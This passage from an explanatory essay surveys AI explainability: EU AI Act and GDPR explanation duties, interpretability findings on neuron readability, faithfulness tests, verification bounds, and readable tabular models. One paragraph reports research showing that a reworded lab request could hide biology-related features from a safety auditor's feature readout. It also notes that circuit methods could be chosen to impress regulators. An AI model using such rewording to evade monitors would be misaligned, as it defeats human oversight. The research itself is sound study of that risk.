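| AI Act, Article 86: explanation for affected people | Originally 2 August 2026; the effect of the postponement is less clear | Probably not, but perhaps of which inputs mattered |
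| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h): information about automated decisions | Already in force | No, but it must describe how the system really used the data |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. For a system that identifies people by their faces, the log must include the times of use, the database searched and the inputs that produced a match. It need not include the model's activations, so it can be much less detailed than the trace that backpropagation keeps during training.

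Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and necessary human oversight. A provider could compile most of this from behavioural tests. The instructions must describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output only "where applicable".

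Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of most kinds of Annex III system and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A loan officer who weighed the score against other evidence can give this explanation without knowing how the network works. If the bank simply followed the score, it probably could not state the main elements without knowing which facts about the applicant affected the score. Because Article 86 is in a different chapter from Articles 12 and 13, lawyers could disagree about whether the right already applies while the high-risk duties are on hold.

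The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a similar right for decisions made entirely by automated means. The EU Court of Justice interpreted it in February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computational step would be enough, for much the same reason that Creel rejects a complete trace as an explanation.

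The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. An agency can work this out with black-box access, by changing one input at a time and rerunning the model. But the words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible explanation taken from a simplified copy of the model that uses different inputs. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

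Rule-based systems can fail these requirements too. In *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning*, published by the French data protection authority, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) note that French law requires public bodies to explain algorithmic decisions about individuals in detail. Some bodies that calculate benefits with plain rules can't do this because their code is decades old and programmers have kept adding to it as the legislation changed.

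## Does gradient descent leave parts that people can read?

Researchers have looked inside trained networks with anywhere from a few dozen neurons to millions, and their results are mixed. One might expect these networks to be at least as messy as the French benefits software, because they are also the product of many small changes and an ordinary loss doesn't reward tidiness.

### Addition on a clock face

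Some of the best-understood trained networks do modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small one-layer network, similar in design to a language model, to add on a "clock" with 113 positions. They trained it on 30 per cent of all possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised these pairs and only much later began to get the others right. The researchers then worked out from its weights how it did the addition.

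The network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, the procedure would go like this:

1. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines the two angles using the formula cos(α + β) = cos α·cos β − sin α·sin β and the matching formula for the sine. The total is 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60.
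3. It scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and 60 degrees. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.
4. Since 0.87 is close to 1, the network repeats the calculation on circles that turn faster. If each hour is 150 degrees, the neighbours score −0.87. Adding both sets of scores gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other.

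The trained network used five circles, although nobody had programmed any trigonometry into it. When the researchers removed the parts of its activations that belonged to these circles, it could no longer add, but removing everything else did not make it worse at adding.

A similar network can learn a different procedure. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The points for 9 and 5 have a midpoint in the direction of 210 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 420, which is the same direction as 60. This "pizza" procedure fails when the two points are opposite each other, as 10 and 4 are, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. On the 59-position clock that Zhong and colleagues used, no two points are exactly opposite, but some come close, and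 the network needs several circles to compensate. Its scores therefore depend on how far apart the two inputs are, which let the researchers distinguish the two procedures. The width of the network and the strength of its attention influenced which procedure it learned.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two procedures are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, so whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description includes. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three medium-sized language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by a version of the clock procedure. The structure is therefore not limited to tiny networks. But modular addition is close to a best case for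 this research, because a short formula gives the right answer for every input and the researchers knew that formula before they started.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Other small networks look much less orderly. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, which shows everything the network can do. The researchers could also make a complete picture for each hidden neuron by plotting its activation at every pixel.

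The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and software made random changes to the networks that drew them. Over many generations, these networks gained neurons and connections. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an ordinary layered one that performs the same computation. They then used gradient descent to train a network with the same layout to draw the same skull.

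To test how the two networks were organised, the researchers varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight mostly distorts the picture in ways that don't correspond to any part of a face.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". "Fractured" means that separate parts do what a single part could do, as if a program had one copy of arithmetic for calculus and another for physics. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other. In an image generator, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. The researchers suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it limits how well those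 models generalise and continue learning.

The skull shows that a well-organised solution can exist for a given layout without gradient descent finding it. It is weaker evidence about language models. Reusing parts does little for a network that draws one picture, whereas a language model has to cover an enormous range of text with a limited number of weights. Picbreeder's visitors may also have favoured networks whose random changes gave interesting pictures, which is very similar to what the single-weight test measures. Kumar and colleagues call it a toy domain and don't claim that Picbreeder's method is better. They expect evolution to produce the same disorder when it aims at one fixed target, and think that gradient descent with a different kind of goal might avoid it.

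### The cat-and-car neuron again

One of the best-known pieces of evidence for disorder inside image classifiers was an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the standard reading, that as far as anyone can tell the neuron isn't responding to something cats and cars share. Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish that reading as a co-author of *Zoom In* but rejected it in October 2026. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the main examples and that most neurons are understandable as they are.

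Cammarata thinks the neuron detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026) reports that fox faces and some flames and jets of water also excite it, and that rounded shapes suppress it. "A V shape" is a better explanation than "cats or cars" because it covers these cases and predicts what the neuron won't respond to.

Researchers had missed the shape partly because of their tools. They used gradients to generate images that activated a neuron as strongly as possible. According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, these images included whiskers and fur because InceptionV1's training data contained many animals. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked for what suppressed it most.

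The essay also reinterprets the circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. 高 reports that these neurons appear to detect a symmetrical object facing the camera, which may be a dog or a car. Cammarata adds that nothing later in the network reads out the particular combination in which the car was supposedly hidden. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

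When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a network of about the same size on the same data, but with a more modern architecture, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable, though in the smaller ones a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car that had separate neurons in the larger ones. If this holds up, readability depends on a network's design as well as on gradient descent. Cammarata judged which neurons were "easy to interpret", although anyone can browse the network online.

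He also cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The 10 neurons covered broader categories of shapes, and one responded to rings as well as curves of many orientations. This is evidence against the idea that networks combine unrelated features when they have too few neurons. But the test may be an easy one, because the curve detectors in an early layer are already related and merge naturally. A later layer, whose neurons have to distinguish things like violins and terriers, would be harder to shrink without mixing unrelated features.

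### What counts as one job

Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights. Its neurons can take positive or negative values, and the audits treat each sign as a separate "pole". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

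In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variance in their neuron's activity. By this measure, the project's most generous, only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable.

The figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent, three years apart, are not directly comparable. They concern different models, and much better AI systems did the explaining in 2026. They also use different standards. The essay mentions a neuron for the Titanic that activates more weakly for other voyages and the technology of the period. In a sample of 1,000 words, such a neuron might fire at strength 10 on two words about the Titanic, at strength 3 on 50 words about other voyages, and not at all on the rest.

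| Standard | Result for this neuron |
|---|---|
| Look only at activations above half the maximum | One job: the Titanic |
| Look at all activations | Two related jobs: the Titanic and other voyages |
| Require "the Titanic" to capture more than half of the variance | Not explained, since it captures about 28 per cent |

The neuron is the same in every row. Cammarata acknowledges in a long note that the share of neurons with one function depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what one regards as a single thing, for example whether similar idioms in two languages count as one. Among strong activations in the small samples he has examined more closely, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures. He wants readers to treat any single score as a rough guide, and says he included one mainly because early reviewers felt lost without a number.

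Cammarata cares more about why several things share a neuron. He thinks a neuron usually starts with one meaning and then takes on related ones, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because someone determined could find a chain of associations between almost any two things. Watching the neuron change during training helps, since the links then have to appear in order. Researchers could also run the same analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for such networks.

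### Tests of the descriptions

A description that predicts when a neuron will fire is harder to produce by free association. DeepTech深科技 reports a test in which AI agents used the descriptions of 200 randomly chosen neurons to write new texts that should activate them and similar texts that should not. Where the descriptions could be evaluated, 76 per cent of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, and 11 per cent of the similar texts activated it too.

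In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is the easier kind of test, because even the description "Colorado" would work quite well for a neuron that fires on American states. They also used descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations word by word, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. They accept that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

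Tigges and colleagues argue in the companion paper that weak activations matter little anyway. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the selected groups to zero, the average loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. But a small rise in the average can hide large rises on a few tokens. The average would also rise by about 2.9 per cent if the loss nearly quadrupled on one token in a hundred and stayed the same on the others.

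inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest and the largest model, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The model that Goodfire tested also has a group of neurons that is always active, which the companion paper left alone. Counting that group, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons rather than 8.

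Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied what neurons do to the rest of the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" to the output in both cases, though the texts that activate it seem unrelated. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. These findings support Cammarata's view that neurons are tidier than they look, and show that a description of a neuron's inputs can miss its function.

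All these results depend on which texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing the methods on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, and on patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. People most need an explanation when a model does something unexpected, and ordinary text may contain few such cases.

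### Naming the neurons and understanding the computation

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety, responded that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. He also thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

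Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring how much of a network someone understands, so Hilton's figure is best read as a judgement that the amount is tiny. It is compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent because Cammarata counts neurons that have a recognisable job, while Hilton is talking about the workings of the whole model, including how those neurons combine to produce an answer.

The modular addition networks show the difference on a small scale. Both the clock and the pizza procedure represent numbers as points on circles. Someone who had labelled those circles correctly would still not know whether the network adds angles or averages points, and so could not predict whether it would be less sure of its answer when the inputs lie nearly opposite each other. Kumar and colleagues' complaint is also about organisation. A model with one neuron for addition in calculus and another for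 addition in physics would be fractured even if both neurons were labelled accurately.

A large model also has too many neurons for one person to read about, like the imagined Bayesian network with a billion labelled nodes. Even someone who read about them all would have to work out how the neurons affect one another. AI agents can do much of this reading, and DeepTech深科技 reports that Cammarata's team has used them to examine as many as 100,000 attribution graphs. Somebody still has to turn the results into an account that people can check.

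The labels also describe only the neurons in the MLP blocks, not the attention patterns or the residual stream. Without labels for the attention patterns, even a complete set of correct neuron labels would leave the "Aunt Sally" prediction unexplained. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If so, both sides of the older debate were partly right, but about different parts of the model.

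Cammarata concedes much of this. Newsroom America reports that he thinks some people have taken his claims too far, that he doesn't regard the work as a full solution, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The labels can be useful even without a full solution. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, although they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

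An independent labelling study, which inneratom-ai has promised, could show whether other people also arrive at about 90 per cent, but it would not settle the disagreement with Hilton. Tigges and colleagues simulated neurons one at a time. To address the disagreement, researchers could replace thousands of neurons at once with simulations based only on their descriptions, then check which of the model's abilities survive on both ordinary and unusual texts. If most of them did, 0.01 per cent would be hard to defend. If small errors in the descriptions added up until the model failed, investigators could still use the labels to decide where to look, but they would have to work out the computation separately.

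## Are the explanations true of the model, and is there only one?

Even if every neuron had an accurate label, an explanation built from the labels could be wrong about how the neurons work together. An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation the model performs. In experiments that test faithfulness, researchers have found that some widely used explanations change a great deal when the input changes slightly, and that several incompatible explanations can pass the same test.

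### Using an explanation to predict an intervention

As with the probe for ethnicity, a layer may contain information that the model doesn't use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with human vision. Researchers can use activity in many parts of the visual system to tell what kind of object a person is looking at, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will categorise it.

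Switching off a component shows whether the model depends on it, but not what it does. When neuroscientists briefly silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing breaks down at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their singing. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, so its immediate effect is larger than the region's own contribution.

In a more demanding test, researchers use the explanation to predict the result of activation patching. Suppose a network is given two pairs of shapes and must determine whether both pairs show the same relation. An analyst thinks the network computes whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and then compares the two results.

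1. In the first run, the left pair is two circles and the right pair is a star and a square. The results are "same" and "different", so the answer is "no".
2. In the second run, the left pair is a circle and a star, so its result is "different".
3. The analyst copies the activations that supposedly hold the left result from the second run into the first. Both results should now be "different", and the answer should change to "yes".

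Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer. Like other measures of faithfulness, it depends on the analyst's choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey of tests that switch off parts of a network. The survey found that the scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in method.

### Features that change with the wording

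Researchers usually check a replacement model by measuring how closely it reproduces the original's activations on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, also tested how changes in wording affect the features of nine sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five small open models.

In each sentence they chose a word with many dictionary senses and reworded only the text before it, because later words can't affect the activations at that position. The test then went as follows:

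1. They replaced one earlier word with a synonym, ran the variants through the model, and recorded the activations at the chosen word.
2. They noted the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These ranges define a box that contains all the recorded activations.
3. They used gradient steps to search the box for the point that most changed the list of the 20 most active features.
4. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on either. If 15 of the 20 stay, the overlap is 15/25, or 0.6.

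They repeated the test after replacing all the earlier content words with synonyms, and again after a language model had rephrased the sentence. The table gives the overlap in each model's worst layer.

| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, rephrased | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
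| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |

An overlap of 0.27 means that about eight or nine of the 20 features stayed on the list, and 0.05 means that about two did.

These figures probably overstate how much a single rewording changes the features. The search can combine the lowest value of one coordinate with the highest value of another, so the point it finds may not correspond to any sentence. This also affects the paper's main example, a request for help with culturing a sample in a laboratory. Ladner and Althoff searched the box for activations that suppressed four specific biological features, and they take the result to show that replacing "someone" with "somebody" hides those features from a safety auditor. An auditor who read the features of the reworded sentence itself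 might still see them.

A change in the features isn't necessarily a fault in the explanation either. The model's prediction of the next word changed on 21 per cent of the one-synonym paraphrases. Its computation had changed in those cases, so a faithful explanation would change too. It would help to know the overlap for only the paraphrases that left the model's output almost unchanged.

### Putting a limit on the error

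Ladner and Althoff also measured faithfulness more directly, as the largest difference, in any coordinate and anywhere in the box, between the replacement network's output and what it is supposed to reproduce. This maximum is usually too hard to compute exactly, so they found lower and upper bounds on it.

The two-weight model shows how such limits work. After training it computes 1.5·relu(x). Suppose a replacement computes 1.4·relu(x), and x lies between 1 and 2. At x = 2 the outputs differ by 0.2, so the maximum difference is at least 0.2. A verifier is a program that proves statements about a network. A crude one would calculate that the original's output lies between 1.5 and 3 and the replacement's between 1.4 and 2.8, and so that they differ by at most 1.6. This limit is correct but much larger than necessary. A better verifier uses the fact that both outputs depend on the same x, and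 can prove a limit of 0.2.

The verifier that Ladner and Althoff used passes a whole set of activations through the network at once. It treats linear steps exactly and replaces each nonlinear step with a straight line plus a margin of error. For the first layer of the Llama autoencoder, the median worst error lay between 0.055 and 0.225 in the one-synonym boxes, and between about 0.19 and 1.9 in the boxes for rephrased sentences. Later layers were less faithful. Both the lower and upper limits on the error rose there, so the verifier's added margin can't be the only reason.

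Retraining the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors cut the certified upper limit by about 90 per cent. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14 and made the autoencoder somewhat less accurate on the original sentences. The median limit was still about 50, although the activations in a typical box vary by less than 1 in either direction.

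Only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed on the list after retraining, which Ladner and Althoff attribute mainly to the fragility of GPT-2 itself. More may stay on it in practice, because the proof covers the worst case. The count is also hard to interpret because only about 14 features are active on an average sentence, so a list of 20 presumably includes some that were already inactive.

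### Two readings of the same neurons

A model may have more than one faithful explanation. For example, one small network computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which returns 1 when exactly one of its inputs a and b is 1. The network has two hidden neurons, p = relu(a + b) and q = relu(2a + 2b − 1), and its output is 3p − 2q.

| Inputs a, b | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
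| 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

To describe this network with logic gates, an analyst has to decide which activations count as "on". If p is on from 1 upwards and q is on only at 3, then p means "a or b", q means "a and b", and the output is "p but not q". The analyst could equally count p as on only at 2 and q as on from 1 upwards. The neurons then swap meanings and the output becomes "q but not p", yet both accounts fit every number in the table.

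An analyst can tell the two accounts apart by intervening on p. With both inputs at 0, the analyst sets p to 2, its value when both inputs are 1. The output becomes 6, which counts as 1 if every output above one half does. The "p but not q" account predicts this, whereas "q but not p" predicts 0 and is therefore wrong.

Interventions can support more than one explanation of the same model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in logic gates, or more than 45,000 in total. They also used interventions to test two candidate algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways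 of matching them to the neurons.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Some of these differ only in where in the network they place the same algorithm, which may not matter to someone who wants to know what the network does. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because less of the network went unused. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues give an example in which a symmetry of the network swaps the two simplest explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them.

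### Alternative circuits in language models

We can expect alternative circuits in large networks too, because different sets of components can have the same effect. Suppose four components raise the score of an answer by 5, 4, 3 and 2. The first and last together add 7, and so do the middle two. If the answer needs a score of 6, either pair is enough, even though they have no component in common. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a general version of this. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a network's size that some with little overlap must produce almost the same result.

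The evidence on whether such alternatives matter is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs used to find circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The resulting circuits had different parts but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* varied seven defensible choices about the method of analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. The second result is more worrying for an audit, because a company could pick the method whose result looks best in a statement to a regulator.

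*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups that supposedly produce a language model's answers. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The ambiguity may therefore be greatest for the uncertain decisions that people most want explained.

Replacement models are similarly ambiguous, since two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn different features. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that the larger groups of directions these features occupy are more reproducible than the individual features. An analyst might therefore be able to trust a broad description even when its details depend on the training run.

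### Mappings that do the work themselves

In the XOR network, the analyst only chose where each neuron switches on. In a larger network, the quantities in an algorithm are usually spread over many neurons, so the analyst needs a mapping to recover them. In the theory of causal abstraction, an algorithm and a network correspond under such a mapping when interventions have matching effects in both.

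Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task corresponds to any network that solves it, so the theory places almost no limit on explanations. Their main assumptions are that each input produces a distinct pattern of activations in every layer, that suitable activations can produce every output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

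The mapping achieves this by performing the computation that, according to the explanation, the network performs. Each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, so a complex enough mapping can identify the input from that pattern and calculate what the algorithm would have computed. After an intervention, it can set the activations to values that make the rest of the network produce the required answer.

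Sutter and colleagues tested whether a simple algorithm explains how language models complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the next word should be "Juana". With a flexible mapping between the algorithm and the model, the algorithm passed 100 per cent of the intervention tests on models with random weights, which can't do the task. When the researchers allowed only linear mappings, the score rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training.

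Linear mappings are safer but can still mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in *Parasite Features*. In a language model, one direction determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Someone adds a neuron that records the gender of the sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose the neuron's value is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the value along the verb direction is −1 for any singular subject. An analyst treats an equal mixture of the two as one feature and copies its value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man. The sum of the two values has to rise by 4, so each rises by 2. The verb value goes from −1 to 1, and the model outputs "are". Gender appears to control the verb, but the mapping created the connection. The researchers found features of this kind in trained models, for both grammatical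 agreement and two-digit addition.

### Choosing between rival explanations

Philosophers had a similar dispute decades ago. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, with a loose enough mapping, ordinary physical objects implement almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, are willing to accept that a network implements every algorithm that some mapping assigns to it, but they deny that every such algorithm explains the network. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs not used to find the mapping.

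The flexible mappings failed a test of this kind. Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on one set of names, and its accuracy was low on another set. Geiger and colleagues also cite a more successful case, in which researchers used linear mappings to find the quantities a model used to decide whether a price lay between two limits. What they found helped predict how the model would do on variants of the task, such as prices in Turkish lira.

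Others reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Physicists can describe motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues accept that uniqueness may not matter if people only want to predict or control a network. It matters more in a dispute about responsibility. If one explanation of a loan refusal relies on the applicant's postcode and another doesn't, a court needs to know which is right.

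In a case like that, investigators should look for an input or intervention for which the two explanations predict different results, and test it on the original model. If they can't find one, nothing they can observe will show that one explanation is right and the other wrong.

### How hard such questions are to answer

Finding an explanation can take an impractical amount of computation. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model whose inputs are all yes-or-no. In the table, "easy" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no method can guarantee this for every model of that kind, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

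| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it, whatever the others are? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| If only some inputs are known, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

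For a linear model, one can answer the first question by changing the most influential inputs first. For a tree, one can count how many answers would have to change to reach each leaf with the opposite decision. No such shortcut always works for a network. If a network has 30 inputs and someone says that three of them settle the decision, checking every combination of the other 27 takes about 134 million runs, and with 300 inputs the check is impossible.

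These results support Rudin's preference for rules and points over networks, but they measure difficulty relative to the model's size. Questions about a decision tree that matches a large ReLU network would be "easy" by this measure, even though the tree would be too large to store.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) show that many versions of the search for circuits are computationally hard, some even if an approximate answer will do. More modest versions are tractable. Verifying a network is also hard in general. Ladner and Althoff cite a 2017 proof that it is hard even for basic questions, such as whether any input in a given range leads to a misclassification.

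Worst-case hardness of this kind rules out a fast method that works for every network, but a particular network may still be easy to analyse, as the two-weight model is. Training might also tend to produce easier networks than those in the proofs, or designers could deliberately aim for them. An answer may also be easy to check once someone has found it. If an analyst says that changing two inputs would reverse a loan decision, one run of the model can confirm it. Confirming that no single change would reverse the decision takes one run per input, but the number of combinations to rule out grows quickly with the number of changes.

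### What verifiers can prove

Because exact verification is hard, verifiers for large networks usually can't prove every true claim. Any claim they do prove is true, but their margins of error are sometimes too wide to prove a claim that is also true. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses such verifiers to find circuits in image models. They can prove that a circuit agrees with the whole model throughout a continuous range of inputs, or that it still agrees when the activations outside the circuit vary within set limits. Standard methods only test a circuit on examples. The circuits found with verifiers were much more robust than those found by standard methods, but a proof for one range of inputs doesn't cover images outside it.

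For language models, verification still works only on separate pieces. Ladner and Althoff handled one layer and one sentence at a time, which took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop, so all 12 layers of GPT-2 would take about 17 minutes per sentence. They also handled the Llama autoencoder, which has 131,072 features, but its sharp switching between features made the bounds looser than for GPT-2.

A proof for a whole model would have to connect these pieces, so the set of activations that could leave each block must fit inside the set the verifier has checked for the next one. In practice, the margins of error grow from block to block until the result is too imprecise to be useful. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes of activations Ladner and Althoff checked were about five times too small to connect. They propose enlarging the boxes, giving the verifier more time and retraining the model to be less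 fragile, but they have not yet verified a complete language model this way.

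## What do symbolic and readable models cost, and do they stay readable?

People can read all of a short rule list, so it avoids the difficulties of verifying and explaining a network. But it may predict less accurately than the network, and how much less depends mainly on the kind of data. There is older evidence on whether people can still read such a list after years of additions.

### Tables with named columns

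Readable models do best on tables whose columns already mean something, such as loan applications. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 24 real tables by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, averaged 0.9094. An explainable boosting machine, an additive model that learns its curves from small trees, averaged 0.9080. Three compact models averaged between 0.8980 and 0.9003. Out of 10,000 pairs of a positive and a negative case, the compact models would misorder about 100 more than LightGBM. The explainable boosting machine would misorder about 14 more, which a bank might well accept in exchange for curves it can inspect.

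Results for single decision trees vary much more. In *XNNTab* (2025), a tree had an F1 score of 0.735 on one of seven datasets, close to the 0.750 of XGBoost, another method that adds up many trees. On a different dataset, the tree scored only 0.448 against XGBoost's 0.638.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 real tabular datasets. For predicting quantities, the most accurate were explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. For yes-or-no predictions, the ranking of methods wasn't stable, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably show which method would be most accurate, so it makes sense to try several. The researchers limited decision trees to six questions in a row because deeper trees could have thousands of nodes.

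None of these comparisons includes the strongest current competitors, tabular foundation models. These are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table, such a network reads the rows with known answers and predicts the others without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the end-of-October standings on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. The table shows four of the 99 entries. "Gap" is how much lower the best method's error was than the listed model's on each dataset, averaged over datasets.

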